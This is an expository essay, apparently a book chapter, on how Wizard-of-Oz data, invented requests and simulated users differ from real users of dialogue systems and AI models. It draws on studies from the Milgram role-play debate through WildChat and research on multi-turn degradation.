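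Individual techniques can also lose their advantage outside the laboratory. Most dialogue programs kept only their best guess at what the caller had said. Laboratory studies had shown that programs were more robust to recognition errors when they kept many possible guesses, with a probability for each. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, Jason Williams of AT&T tested such a program on four kinds of information: routes, stops, dates and times. To his surprise, accuracy improved for two and got worse for the other two. He identified technical causes that only public use had exposed, such as parameter settings and the quality of the statistical models, so callers' motives do not fully explain the result.

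### Can people act as if they had a need?

The bus recruits were asking about buses they had no intention of catching. In the 1960s and 1970s, social psychologists argued at length over whether people can convincingly act as if a pretend situation were real, because they wanted a way to avoid deceiving their subjects. The best-known case of such deception was Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter told people to give someone else stronger and stronger electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the subjects didn't know this, and 65% of them continued to the highest level, 450 volts.

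Kelman (1967), in *Human use of human subjects*, criticised the reliance on deception and proposed role playing as a promising alternative. Experimenters would tell subjects the truth and ask them to act as if the situation were real. Geller (1975), in *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience*, quotes Kelman's argument that such methods "use the subjects' motivation to cooperate rather than to bypass it". But Kelman accepted, in a passage reproduced in *Deception in Experiments*, that many significant problems probably couldn't be studied without deception, at least with the methods of the time.

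Jonathan Freedman replied in 1969 that role playing would mostly be a return to "the prescientific days when intuition and consensus took the place of data". The worry is that people who say what they would do are only reporting their beliefs about behaviour, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. For example, both Yale students and psychiatrists failed to predict Milgram's results.

Defenders of role playing answered that Freedman had confused imagining a situation with acting in it. His complaint applies to studies where a class hears an experiment described and guesses what people would do. He admitted that he knew of no study that put fully informed subjects through the whole procedure, with all its props. O'Leary, Tomich and Willis then ran one in 1970. Their students read excerpts from Milgram's description of his method, which made it clear that nobody was getting shocked, and 70% still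 went to 450 volts. Don Mixon used only a paper diagram of the shock machine, and six of his ten male subjects acted out giving the highest shock. Both figures are close to Milgram's, although the 95% confidence interval for Mixon's ten subjects runs from about 26% to 88%.

Other comparisons that Geller reviews were less favourable:

- Willis and Willis (1970) found that role players, like deceived subjects, conformed more to a partner who seemed more competent. The role players did not reproduce a subtler effect that the researchers had predicted, though a later study by Wahl did obtain it.
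- Holmes and Bennett (1974) found that role players could simulate deceived subjects' reports of anxiety but not the bodily responses that went with it.

Arthur Miller pointed out in 1972 that even a perfect match in results wouldn't show that they had the same cause. Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, used this argument against Mixon, asking how he could tell whether his six men were obeying him or just playing "the role of an actor". Movahedi thought the rules for being in a situation might differ from the rules for pretending to be in it. Mixon's other experiments also give some reason for caution. When he described part of Milgram's experiment and asked people to say how it would continue, the obedience they predicted ranged from zero to 90% depending on how he worded the description.

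Most of these studies compared role players with deceived subjects, who were also in a contrived situation. Geller relays the objection that both methods are attempts to simulate the real world, so researchers should check each against it. The Pittsburgh studies did something like that by comparing recruits with real callers. The recruits could do the obvious parts of being a caller, such as naming a place and confirming a time. They were less like real callers where being in a hurry, or waiting at a stop for a particular bus, would change what a person does. This fits the more sceptical psychologists' view fairly well, though it isn't a clean test because the groups also differed in noise and population.

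A labeller inventing requests for an AI assistant is further from real use than the bus recruits were, because the recruits had to get an answer from a working system, while the labeller only has to imagine what someone would ask. By Movahedi's account, both sides of the dispute agreed that imagining could not replace an experiment.

There is some evidence on the other side. In a study of conformity, Sakai found that role playing did not predict people's actual behaviour, but that estimates of what a typical person would do could, if the people making them knew the rules and norms of the situation. If this carries over to requests, it might be better to ask someone who knows the users well what they typically ask than to tell a stranger to pretend to be one. Whether it does is very uncertain, because deciding whether to go along with a group is much narrower than deciding what to ask.

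### What a script puts into the data

Pittsburgh's researchers had real callers to check against, but the builders of most language datasets in the 2010s did not. The procedure that de Vries and colleagues recommended in 2020 has four steps:

1. Find a population of people who would benefit from a language interface for a particular task.
2. Have a wizard simulate the interface for that task, and record the conversations together with the commands the wizard gives the machine.
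3. Train a model on the recordings.
4. Let people from the same population use the model, and measure how satisfied they are compared with a rival model or an ordinary interface.

They were not very concerned about whether users knew that a human "wizard" was writing the replies. They thought that by 2020 the wizard's slowness might reveal this anyway. They cared much more about who the users were and why they were asking.

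MultiWOZ, the 2018 collection of about 10,000 conversations, departs from this procedure by giving users a script. In one example, the user has to find a cheap hotel with free parking and wifi, and book it for six people for three nights from Tuesday. If the booking fails, the user should try two nights. The script was assembled by a program and includes the odd phrase that the hotel "should be in the type of hotel". The user's first message asks for somewhere cheap and adds that "it should be in a type of hotel". Someone who wanted a room would be very unlikely to put it that way. The wizard finds a hotel, but the booking fails, so the wizard asks about another day or a shorter stay. The user adds one word to the script's wording and replies "how about only 2 nights".

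Using pictures, as the bus experiments did, would have prevented this copying, but the script would still have determined the course of the conversation. A MultiWOZ user never needs more than two attempts to find a hotel, because the second set of preferences always works. Users also finish each booking before starting the next, so they never change their minds about a restaurant after seeing the train times, though someone planning a real trip might well do so. De Vries and colleagues think it possible, and perhaps likely, that models trained on these conversations would struggle when users depart from the script, but they infer this from the scripts and don't test it.

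People who work without a script still don't have a need of their own. For Spider, a dataset of questions about databases, 11 computer science students wrote questions to cover particular patterns in SQL, a language for querying databases. Some of the questions read like translated code, such as one asking for customers who bought the product "food" at least once. The students didn't want to know the answers, and someone who did would be unlikely to think in terms of the database's columns.

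The clearest contrast comes from programs that answer questions about pictures. Helping blind people was part of the motivation for VQA, a 2015 dataset of more than 750,000 such questions. But sighted online workers wrote the questions about photographs from an existing collection. Their task was to stump a smart robot, described in the instructions, with questions any human could easily answer.

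The VizWiz project later collected questions from blind people, who photographed their surroundings with their phones and asked what they wanted to know. Almost all of the questions began with "what" rather than a narrower opening such as "how many" or "is it". They were often conversational and sometimes incomplete. Answering 21% of them required reading text in the picture. Many could not be answered because the photograph was poor or showed the wrong thing. Models of the time did badly on VizWiz, especially when they had to read text.

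This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of need either. The two groups differed in eyesight, in their instructions and in the pictures they asked about, and asking people to stump a robot would distort anyone's questions. But some of the differences follow from the blind users' situation. A sighted worker looking at a clear picture has no reason to ask what is written on a tin, and can see whether a question is answerable. Training a program only on such workers' questions gives it few examples in which the right response is that it can't tell.

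De Vries and colleagues also criticize datasets that are even further from real use, or that capture only part of it. In one synthetic dataset, the "user" books a table and then changes the number of diners, the city, the cuisine and the price range, one after another, in almost identical sentences. Some datasets come from games, such as finding an object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions, which few people would want an assistant for. Search-engine logs contain real questions from people who wanted the answers, but the datasets made from them keep just one question at a time. In a small Wizard-of-Oz study of people querying a database, 36% of questions depended on something earlier in the conversation.

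### Flawed training data, realistic tests

De Vries and colleagues don't insist that all data meet this standard, because realistic data was expensive and the models of the time needed many examples. They suggest making tests realistic first, with small amounts of data from real use, and accept that developers could still train on data with low ecological validity. A realistic test would show directly how far the model generalised.

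Estimating a completion rate of about 67% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 340 independent calls, which was about a week's traffic on the Pittsburgh line. Collecting enough real conversations to replace MultiWOZ would have taken far longer.

A realistic test, however, has to involve live users. Researchers often tested dialogue systems by giving them a recorded human conversation up to some point and checking the next reply. This hides any mistake the system would have made earlier, because the recording continues from the wizard's correct reply. A live user would have had to correct the mistake, perhaps in words that never appear in the training data because the wizard didn't make that mistake.

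Measuring a gap also doesn't supply the examples needed to close it. A developer who tests a picture-question program on blind users will find out that it can't read labels, but still has to get examples of labels from somewhere. The concession is therefore most convincing where a model can already do what users need and only has to cope with different phrasing. It is weaker where the invented requests leave out a whole kind of need, such as that of the callers who wanted only the time of their usual bus.

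Realistic training data doesn't remove the need for realistic tests. The teams in the 2010 challenge had access to years of recorded calls from the Pittsburgh public when they built their systems, but the controlled test still ranked the wrong system first.

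## Do human wizards act as a good machine should?

A wizard's replies are worth copying only if a machine in the same position should give them. Wizards have one clear advantage over programmers in their lifelong experience of rescuing conversations that are going wrong.

### Getting by on garbled text

The best evidence that wizards act as a good machine should comes from Skantze's *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003). Skantze paired eight users, who had to find their way across a simulated campus, with eight operators, the wizards, who gave them directions. The operators had a map of the whole campus but couldn't hear the user or see where they were. They read the user's words on a screen, as transcribed by a speech recogniser that got about 42% of them wrong. None of the operators had experience designing dialogue systems, and Skantze gave them no instructions about handling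 errors. The users knew that the operator was a person, though a device distorted the operator's voice.

Dialogue systems of the time often responded to a garbled sentence by saying they hadn't understood or asking the caller to repeat it. The operators did this only about a third of the time. Otherwise they continued with the directions or asked about the user's surroundings. In one exchange, the operator asked if there was a wooden house ahead. The user said "I pass the wooden house now", which reached the operator as "yes crossing address now". The operator then asked whether the user could see a restaurant sign. The answer would show whether the operator had the right place in mind, without the user having to repeat anything.

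After a question like this, the operator was significantly less likely to find the user's next sentence incomprehensible. Neither asking for a repeat nor giving more directions brought this improvement. Skantze later examined why in a thesis chapter, *Exploring non-understanding recovery*. The questions probably helped because asking about landmarks drew answers in words the recogniser's language model covered, and the operator had some idea of what to expect. By contrast, when one user said "that's right", a phrase the model didn't cover, and was asked to repeat it, the second version came out garbled too. The answers to questions weren't shorter, averaging 8.6 words, compared with 7.4 after the operator admitted not understanding.

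The users said afterwards that the operators had almost always understood them, which was far from true. They rated their own performance lower when the task took longer and when the operator admitted more often to not understanding. How often the operator actually failed to understand made no detectable difference to these ratings.

The operators chose their own reactions, which weakens the comparison. They may have asked about landmarks when they already had a fair idea of where the user was, and asked for a repeat when they were lost. If so, questions about landmarks would look more effective than they are.

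Bohus and Rudnicky avoided most of this problem in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (2005), an experiment with a telephone program for booking conference rooms. When the program couldn't interpret a caller, it chose at random among ten ways to respond. The researchers counted a response as successful if the program correctly understood what the caller said next. Moving on to a different question succeeded 64.4% of the time, the highest rate of the ten, while asking the caller to repeat succeeded 33.7% of the time. The program could move on only when it had another way to complete the booking, and those moments may have been easier. But the two studies have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion, so Skantze's untrained operators had probably found a better method than many designers were using.

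It won't suit every task. When the exact words matter, as with a name, asking again may be the only option. Skantze's chapter cites experiments by Schlangen and Fernández in which people asked for clarification much more often when taking dictation than when solving a problem together. It is also uncomfortable for users to believe wrongly that they have been understood. On the campus, a wrong guess would usually become obvious at the next landmark, but if an assistant guesses what someone wants in a long document, the mistake may go unnoticed for much longer.

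### An expert with two seconds to choose

In the other half of the same experiment, Dan Bohus played the wizard. Whenever the program failed to understand a caller, he picked one of the ten responses, usually within a second or two. He had a large advantage over the program because he knew it very well and could hear the caller.

His choices helped callers whose first language wasn't English a lot. Their tasks succeeded 57.4% of the time with the wizard and 31.6% with random choices. But there were only 12 of these callers, about six in each condition, so a few unusually good or bad ones could account for a fair amount of the difference. For native speakers, the success rate was 85.2% either way. Across all callers, the program understood the next turn 50.1% of the time with the wizard and 46.5% without, too small a difference to detect reliably.

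Bohus asked callers to repeat themselves more often than he used any other response. This was the second-worst option when the program chose at random, succeeding 33.7% of the time, but it succeeded 53.0% of the time when Bohus chose when to use it. A repeat is likely to help if a door slammed while the caller was speaking, but unlikely to help if the caller used a phrase the program can't recognize. Bohus could hear which had happened, but the program couldn't. A program trained to copy him would therefore have to reproduce his choices without the information that made them good. The same problem arises when a labeller has information the model lacks. Bohus and Rudnicky wanted to show that a better way of choosing existed, and did not conclude that a program could learn it from the wizard.

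The expert's way of choosing was not clearly the best available, either. Using only the calls with random choices, the researchers built simple statistical models to predict which response would work. When Bohus picked the response with the highest predicted chance of success, it worked 69.8% of the time, well above his overall rate. The researchers warn that these may have been easy cases, where the right response was obvious. Still, the result suggests that a program might learn more from which responses worked than from which ones an expert preferred.

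### Copying six wizards, and beating the copy

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, tested this idea more directly. They used recordings of a simulated music player for cars. Six wizards, each trained for 45 minutes, had played the machine, and 21 other people had asked them for songs while driving in a simulator. The wizards could read results aloud or show a list on a screen. To imitate speech-recognition errors, software deleted some words from 40% of the drivers' utterances before the wizards saw them.

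The wizards were not very good at this job. *Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data* (Rieser and Lemon, 2008) gives an example in which a driver asks for music by Madonna, and the wizard announces that there are 1,711 items and displays them all. Drivers complained that too much information distracted them from the road. The wizards' average ratings for how they combined speech and screen ranged from 1.67 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. Satisfaction with the wizards fell slightly as they did more sessions.

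The researchers then built a program that behaved like the average wizard. In 177 of the wizards' 793 turns, the wizard had presented search results, and a program copying them needed to learn two things from these decisions:

- **Whether to use speech or the screen.** The wizards tended to read out results when there were fewer than four and to display them otherwise. This simple rule predicted about 94% of their choices.
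- **When to stop asking questions and present something.** None of the learning methods found any pattern that beat guessing. The copy therefore presented its results at random 48% of the time, which was how often the wizards had done so, and otherwise followed a hand-written strategy.

The copy had no upper limit on the length of a list, because the wizards hadn't observed one.

The rival program used reinforcement learning, which needs someone to practise on and a score to aim for. Rieser and Lemon got both from the same recordings. They built a user simulator that added a detail, repeated itself, answered yes or no, or changed the subject about as often as the drivers had in similar situations. For the score, they looked for a formula that predicted how easy the drivers had said each task was:

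$$\text{reward} = -20.2\,L + 11.8\,C + 8.7\,M$$

Here $L$ is the number of turns, $C$ measures task completion and $M$ is a rating of how well the program presented its results. During training there was no driver to give that rating, so they estimated it from the number of results. For lists on the screen, the estimate peaks at about 15 items and then falls faster and faster. Over roughly 20,000 simulated conversations, the program learned to keep asking questions until the list was short enough and then show it immediately.

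Seventeen people then tried both programs, typing their requests while counting objects in a driving simulation. They were recruited subjects with set tasks, although Rieser and Lemon call them real users.

| Average per conversation | Copy of the average wizard | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Items shown on screen | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Length in turns | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward | −628 | 38 |
| "The task was easy" (out of 7) | 4.78 | 5.51 |
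| Good timing of results (out of 7) | 4.42 | 5.36 |
| Would use it in future (out of 7) | 3.86 | 4.68 |

The program that learned by practice did better on every measure in the table, and the differences are statistically significant. There was no difference in how well people did at counting objects.

However, the best-known figure from this work is misleading. Rieser and Lemon report that the reinforcement-learning program gained "almost 18 times more reward" with these users. They seem to have divided the gap between the two scores, 666, by the better score, 38. Such a ratio is meaningless when one score is negative and the other positive. The zero point is also arbitrary, because the formula leaves out the constant that a regression normally includes. If every conversation earned an extra 1,000 points, the averages would be 1,038 and 372, and the better program would have only 2.8 times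 as much reward for the same behaviour.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the long lists. The copy's conversations were about 0.8 turns longer, which accounts for only 16 of the 666 points, and people completed almost all of the tasks with both programs. In one test conversation, a user asked the copy for a blues song and it displayed 175, which resulted in a reward of −6,577. The reward keeps falling without limit as lists get longer, but a user's rating can't go below the bottom of the scale, so the ratings are much better evidence. Users rated the reinforcement-learning program between 0.6 and 0.9 of a point higher out of seven, which is a worthwhile improvement but far smaller than eighteenfold.

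The reinforcement-learning program improved on the average wizard, but nobody compared it with a copy of the best one. The wizards differed significantly in how often they used the screen, and those with the highest ratings varied their behaviour most from session to session. They may have been adapting to the driver or the situation. Pooling six people's decisions and modelling the timing as a weighted coin toss would remove any such skill. A copy of the best wizard might have been much harder to beat, though it would have had only about 30 decisions to learn from, because the six wizards made 177 in total.

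Users did, however, find the copy at least as easy to use as the wizards it imitated. When Rieser and Lemon put the ratings from the original sessions and the later tests on a common scale from 0 to 1, the wizards scored 0.53 for ease, the copy 0.63 and the reinforcement-learning program 0.79. But both programs had easier conditions. The later users typed their requests in English and no software deleted their words, while the original drivers spoke German through artificial noise. It is therefore hard to know how far the reinforcement-learning program surpassed the human wizards.

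The reward formula was also a weakness, because on the wizard data it explained only about an eighth of the variation in drivers' ratings (adjusted $R^2$ = 0.12). When Rieser and Lemon fitted the same kind of formula to the later tests, the figure rose to about 0.5, and shorter conversations and better presentation still went with higher ratings. This suggests that the original formula rewarded roughly the right things. That was enough here because the wizards' worst habit, showing drivers enormous lists, was easy to improve on. If the wizards had been making subtler mistakes, a reward this crude might well have trained the program to make different mistakes.

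The wizard sessions were valuable all the same. They provided the drivers' behaviour for the simulator and the drivers' opinions for the reward, and the successful program needed both. The least useful part of the recordings was what the wizards themselves had decided to do, which is the part that supervised fine-tuning copies. (Whether language models also do better with scores than with written answers is a separate question, since their demonstrations are far more numerous and varied.)

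### Mistakes the wizard never makes

Even data from excellent wizards would lack important examples of how to recover from speech recognition errors. Suppose a caller asks for a room on Thursday morning and the speech recogniser hears "Friday morning". A program will offer a room on Friday, and the caller will object. The program then has to work out which part of the booking was wrong and correct it without losing the rest. A wizard who can hear the caller just offers a room on Thursday, so the recording contains no wrong offer, objection or correction.

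Levin and Passonneau point out in *A WOz Variant with Contrastive Conditions* (2006) that conversations from ordinary Wizard-of-Oz studies rarely contain the misunderstandings typical of machines. This fits Riek's finding that researchers seldom limited what their wizards could recognise. A program trained on such a wizard's replies has few examples of how to respond when it misunderstands someone, which is when examples would help most.

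The problem gets worse as a conversation goes on, because each turn depends on the ones before it. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much worse. Standard learning theory assumes that the situations a program encounters in use come from the same source as its training examples. A program that imitates an expert breaks this assumption, because its actions affect what it encounters next. Once it does something the expert wouldn't have done, it may be in a situation the expert never faced.

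Say that a copy makes a mistake on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of turns, on average, when it is tested on conversations that the expert has handled correctly up to that point. If mistakes had no consequences, a conversation of $T$ turns would contain $T\varepsilon$ of them. With a 2% error rate and ten turns, that is 0.2 mistakes per conversation. Ross and Bagnell showed that when the program has to live with its own mistakes, the number can grow with the square of the length:

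$$\text{extra mistakes} \le T^2\varepsilon = 10^2 \times 0.02 = 2$$

The total can get this high if the errors are concentrated in the opening turn. An average error rate of 2% over ten turns could mean that the program gets the opening turn wrong 20% of the time and gets every later turn right after a good opening. If it never recovers from a bad opening, all ten turns go wrong in one conversation out of five, an average of two mistakes per conversation. If the 2% is spread evenly over the turns instead, a mistake on the first turn can spoil ten turns, a mistake on the second can spoil nine, and so on. The total is then at most $0.02 \times (10 + 9 + \dots + 1) = 1.1$, still more than five times the naive figure of 0.2.

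These are worst cases, because in practice the user often brings the conversation back on track. Rieser and Lemon's copy needed 8.4 turns on average with simulated users but only 5.9 with people. The simulated users mostly supplied whatever detail the program asked for, while people tended to start with the most specific one, such as a song title. A person who notices a mistake can also object to it. But this only helps if the program can handle objections, and a program that has copied a wizard who heard users perfectly has had little chance to learn how.

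Language models face a version of this problem too. During supervised fine-tuning, the model only practises continuing the labeller's text, but when it writes an answer, it continues from tokens it chose itself, including any bad ones. How often these errors compound depends on how well the model generalises. Its earlier training on a huge body of text probably gives it far more experience of corrections and false starts than a system that copies six wizards could have.

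To remedy this, Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that change how the examples are collected. Both train the learner over several rounds and gradually pass control to it from the expert, so the learner's own mistakes help determine which situations it trains on. They proved better guarantees for these methods and tried them on a racing game and a version of Mario Bros. Kelley did something similar in his sessions with his half-finished calendar program. He stepped in at exactly the points where the program needed help, which a wizard who did everything alone could not have found.

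### Giving the wizard the machine's limits

Another remedy is to make the wizard work under the same conditions as the machine. Skantze's operators did this in part, since they read the recogniser's output and couldn't hear the user. Rieser and Lemon's wizards read text with words missing, but real recognisers also often replace words with other words, as when "Yes I have" reached one of Skantze's operators as "what heard".

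Levin and Passonneau proposed taking away the wizard's advantages one at a time. They would compare three arrangements, all of which used the machine's way of producing speech:

1. A wizard sees only what the program would see, including its recognition errors, but can respond freely.
2. A wizard sees the same information and can choose only from the program's own list of actions.
3. The program runs without a wizard.

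If performance drops sharply between the first arrangement and the second, the program's list of actions is too limited, because even a person can't do well with it. If the drop comes between the second and the third, the list is adequate and the program is choosing badly from it. The wizard's choices are then good candidates for copying, because the wizard had the same information and options as the program. An ordinary Wizard-of-Oz study can't separate these explanations, since its wizard has better information, more options and better judgement all at once.

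Ligorio, Epstein and Passonneau later studied restricted wizards on a large scale in *Wizards' Dialogue Strategies to Handle Noisy Speech Recognition* (2010). They collected 913 calls in which ten people ordered books from a simulated library line. Six wizards read the output of a speech recogniser that got roughly half the words wrong. The wizards could use any part of that output to search a catalogue of 71,166 books for similar-looking titles, authors or catalogue numbers, and they spoke to callers by choosing prepared prompts. For instance, when the recogniser produced "roll dwell", the three closest titles were *Cromwell*, *Colin Powell* and *Robert Lowell*.

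The task was hard even for wizards whom the researchers had picked for their skill and motivation. Callers tried to order four books per call, and the wizards correctly identified 2.26 on average. They identified all four in 28% of calls and none in 17%.

The two best wizards did about equally well with nearly opposite approaches. One worked hard to understand each request, asking 4.09 questions per book and often checking for confirmation, and identified 2.69 books per call. The other identified 2.54, asked only 2.28 questions per book and was the quickest to give up on a book and move to the next. Two callers found the second style confusing. The least successful wizards, who identified 1.9 and 2.05 books per call, spent more time puzzling over the garbled text before searching the catalogue.

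Easier callers can't explain these differences between wizards, because every wizard took about 15 calls from every caller. Results varied even more between callers, from an average of 0.96 correct books per call to 3.26. A developer who compared wizards' results without balancing the callers this way could easily mistake the wizard with the easiest callers for the best one to copy.

The two successful styles also show why averaging wizards' behavior is risky. A program that copied both wizards without distinguishing them might question a caller patiently about one book and abruptly abandon the next. Supervised fine-tuning would reward the program for matching the mixture of choices in the data, even though it would be less consistent than either wizard. Ligorio and colleagues suggested building the two styles as separate strategies and choosing between them to suit the caller.

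Restricting wizards seems to make their choices easier to learn. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people picked the right title from search results based on garbled speech. Models using information available to the system predicted their behaviour with up to 82.2% accuracy. No method could predict when Rieser and Lemon's much freer wizards would present results. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that a program can better predict decisions when it has the information people based them on.

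The drawback of the restrictions is that they make the data specific to a particular machine. A wizard who has learned to cope with a recogniser that gets half the words wrong will ask questions that a better recogniser would make unnecessary. A developer who improves the machine may have to collect the examples again. Dahlbäck and colleagues' doubts about predicting future systems apply here too.

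### Facebook M

An unrestricted wizard can also change what users ask for. In August 2015 Facebook began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app, with a small group of users in California. Software handled some of the work, and human helpers did whatever it couldn't, such as making bookings or phoning companies. Facebook hoped the software would learn from the helpers and gradually take over their work.

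Kelley had managed this kind of handover, but only for appointments. M's users could ask for nearly anything and often get it, which gave them reason to try something harder next time. Software of the time couldn't handle many of their requests, and how the helpers completed one unusual errand offered little guidance for the next. Facebook closed M in January 2018, when people were reportedly still handling most requests.

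The closure had other possible causes, including the cost of paying the helpers, so M is weaker evidence than the experiments. But it gives some reason to doubt that requests from real users are always the right ones to collect. M's users had their own purposes and meant what they asked, but their requests reflected what people want from a capable human helper and were a poor guide to what they would have asked the software if it had been answering alone.

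## How do requests invented for training differ from what users ask?

Facebook M's users at least wanted what they asked for, while a labeller who invents a request usually doesn't want what it asks for. For several years, only the companies that ran assistants had enough real requests to compare with invented ones and see how much this mattered. In 2023 researchers began to publish large *user logs*, records of real users' conversations with a deployed assistant.

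Two of these logs hold about a million conversations each, collected on free websites. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) comes from a site where visitors could chat with any of 25 models or compare two side by side. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) comes from one where people could use the models behind ChatGPT if they agreed to let the researchers publish what they typed.

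### Length, tone and topic

Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with five other datasets. People invented the requests in OpenAssistant and Dolly, and a language model wrote those in Alpaca. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish through a browser extension.

| Dataset | Who wrote the requests | Tokens per user turn | Exchanges per conversation | User turns flagged as toxic |
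|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 1.0 | 0.01% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 33 | 2.3 | 0.53% |
| Dolly | Employees | 110 | 1.0 | 0.00% |
| ShareGPT | Users who chose to upload | 94 | 3.5 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free site | 70 | 2.0 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free site | 296 | 2.5 | 6.05% |

Invented requests aren't consistently shorter than real ones, and their length seems to depend mostly on what the developer told people to write. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote about half as much per turn as users in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but Databricks's employees wrote more, probably because some Dolly tasks include a passage to work from. In InstructGPT's data, the worked examples made labellers' requests longer than customers'. WildChat's average is high partly because some users paste in very long texts (the standard deviation is 1,609 tokens).

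Real conversations aren't much longer than invented ones. OpenAssistant's average length falls between those of the two big logs of real conversations, and about 59% of WildChat's conversations are a single exchange. But Dolly has no follow-up messages, so training a model only on Dolly would give it no examples of users replying with a correction.

The difference in tone is much larger. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user turns in WildChat and essentially none in Dolly. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged WildChat turns were sexual. Employees wrote Dolly as an exercise for their employer, and most people would not write sexual content in that setting.

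InstructGPT's data shows a similar gap. Ouyang and colleagues report that 0.9% of the requests for supervised fine-tuning were marked as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of those for training the model that scores answers. Labellers wrote 89% of the first set and 20% of the second, and customers wrote the rest. If each group made sensitive requests at the same rate in both sets, about 8.6% of customers' requests were sensitive and almost none of the labellers' were. The same calculation suggests that about 8.7% of customers' requests and 4.6% of labellers' were ambiguous. These estimates are rough because OpenAI changed its marking scheme during the project and let labellers skip very unclear tasks.

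The evidence on topics is less direct, because *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared users' requests with researchers' datasets rather than with requests invented by labellers. (Siru Ouyang is not the Long Ouyang who led the InstructGPT paper.) GPT-4 labelled the task in each of 94,145 pieces of ShareGPT conversation, and human assessors who checked 100 of the labels found none plainly incorrect. The comparison set was 2,911 language datasets hosted by Hugging Face. More than two thirds were for answering questions or classifying text, while almost all the users wanted the model to write something in free form.

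Researchers had done very little work on some kinds of request that users made. About 3% of requests were for advice, 2.7% for plans and 2.5% for designs. One user was driving an electric car from London to Nice with a daughter, had fixed dates for only some of the stops, and wanted a route with no more than five hours' driving a day. Few datasets of the time contained requests like this.

But researchers built most of those datasets to test programs that did one job each, so it isn't surprising that they don't match what people ask a general assistant. Labellers told to think up varied tasks may well have covered advice and planning better. The study is stronger evidence against turning old research datasets into training requests than against hiring people to invent new ones.

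### One need, two requests

The difference that probably matters most is how much a request leaves out, and averages hide it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, reproduce a short WildChat conversation in which a user wanted to turn a web page into a PDF. The user typed "To make the following website as an PDF" but gave no address, though WildChat's privacy filter may have removed one. The model listed the steps, and the user replied, "Can you do that for me?" The model apologised that it was a text-based AI, and the user left.

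A labeller inventing a request for the same need might write, "How do I save a web page as a PDF in Chrome?" This request is clear, names the browser and needs only one reply. The labeller also assumes that the assistant's job is to explain. The real user wanted someone to do the task, but this became obvious only in their second message. A demonstration based on the invented request could teach a model to give good instructions, but it wouldn't show what to do when a user doesn't want them.

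Zhao and colleagues give other examples of requests that nobody is likely to invent. One user's message reads, in full, "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". A good reply depends on whether this person has already bought the car, wants to get it running or is wondering what to pay. Another user asked if it was wrong to feel depressed, then in the next message asked for PHP code to split a bill among several people.

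How common such requests are depends on the definition. InstructGPT's labellers marked the intent as unclear in only 7.9% of customers' test requests. But a request can have a clear intent and still omit facts the assistant needs, as the junkyard message arguably does.

### When the details arrive late

Models have a lot of trouble when a user leaves something out of a request and adds it later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete requests from existing tests and split each into pieces. One was an arithmetic problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then reveals at most one more fact per turn. A language model played the user, choosing which fact to reveal next and rewording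 it to fit the conversation.

The researchers gave each request to 15 models in three forms: the original, all the pieces at once as a list, and the pieces one at a time. The models did 95% as well with the list as with the original, so cutting up and rewording the requests lowered performance only slightly. When the pieces came one at a time, performance fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 96.6% to 72.6% at writing Python functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% at writing database queries, even though the longer conversations gave it several attempts at each task.

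The models could still do the tasks in the best tenth of runs, where scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs of the same request more than doubled. Models tended to answer before they had the facts, guess the missing details, and keep those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. Splitting a request into just two pieces caused this. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it got on complete requests.

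Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem, because their simulated user always supplies every fact eventually and never changes the subject. This is plausible, but the figures could also overstate it, because few people give exactly one fact per message and real users can object when they see the model heading toward a wrong answer. The experiment also used models from early 2025. It shows a real weakness, but 39% isn't an estimate of what users lose in ordinary conversations.

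Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wanted rather than lacked ability. A remedy aimed at that misreading considerably reduced the loss across several models. If they are right, training data is a plausible cause, because a dataset of complete requests with complete answers rewards a model for answering at once and gives it few examples of waiting, asking, or dropping a wrong guess. Neither paper tests this explanation.

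### Machines that play the user

Training a model to handle such conversations takes many examples, and hiring people to hold them is expensive. Most developers who train assistants this way therefore tell an assistant model to play the user. This reverses the Wizard-of-Oz arrangement, since a machine stands in for the person.

Assistant models don't play users very well, because they are too good at being assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared assistant models playing users with a simulator trained on real users. They took about 344,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o summarise what each user was trying to do. They then fine-tuned a model to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would leave.

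An AI-text detector rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human, compared with 80% for a model trained to simulate users and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation at the right point. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o stopped playing the user and answered its own question about 61% of the time, while the trained simulator did so about 6% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in character better than GPT-4o, so a more capable assistant isn't necessarily better at playing a user.

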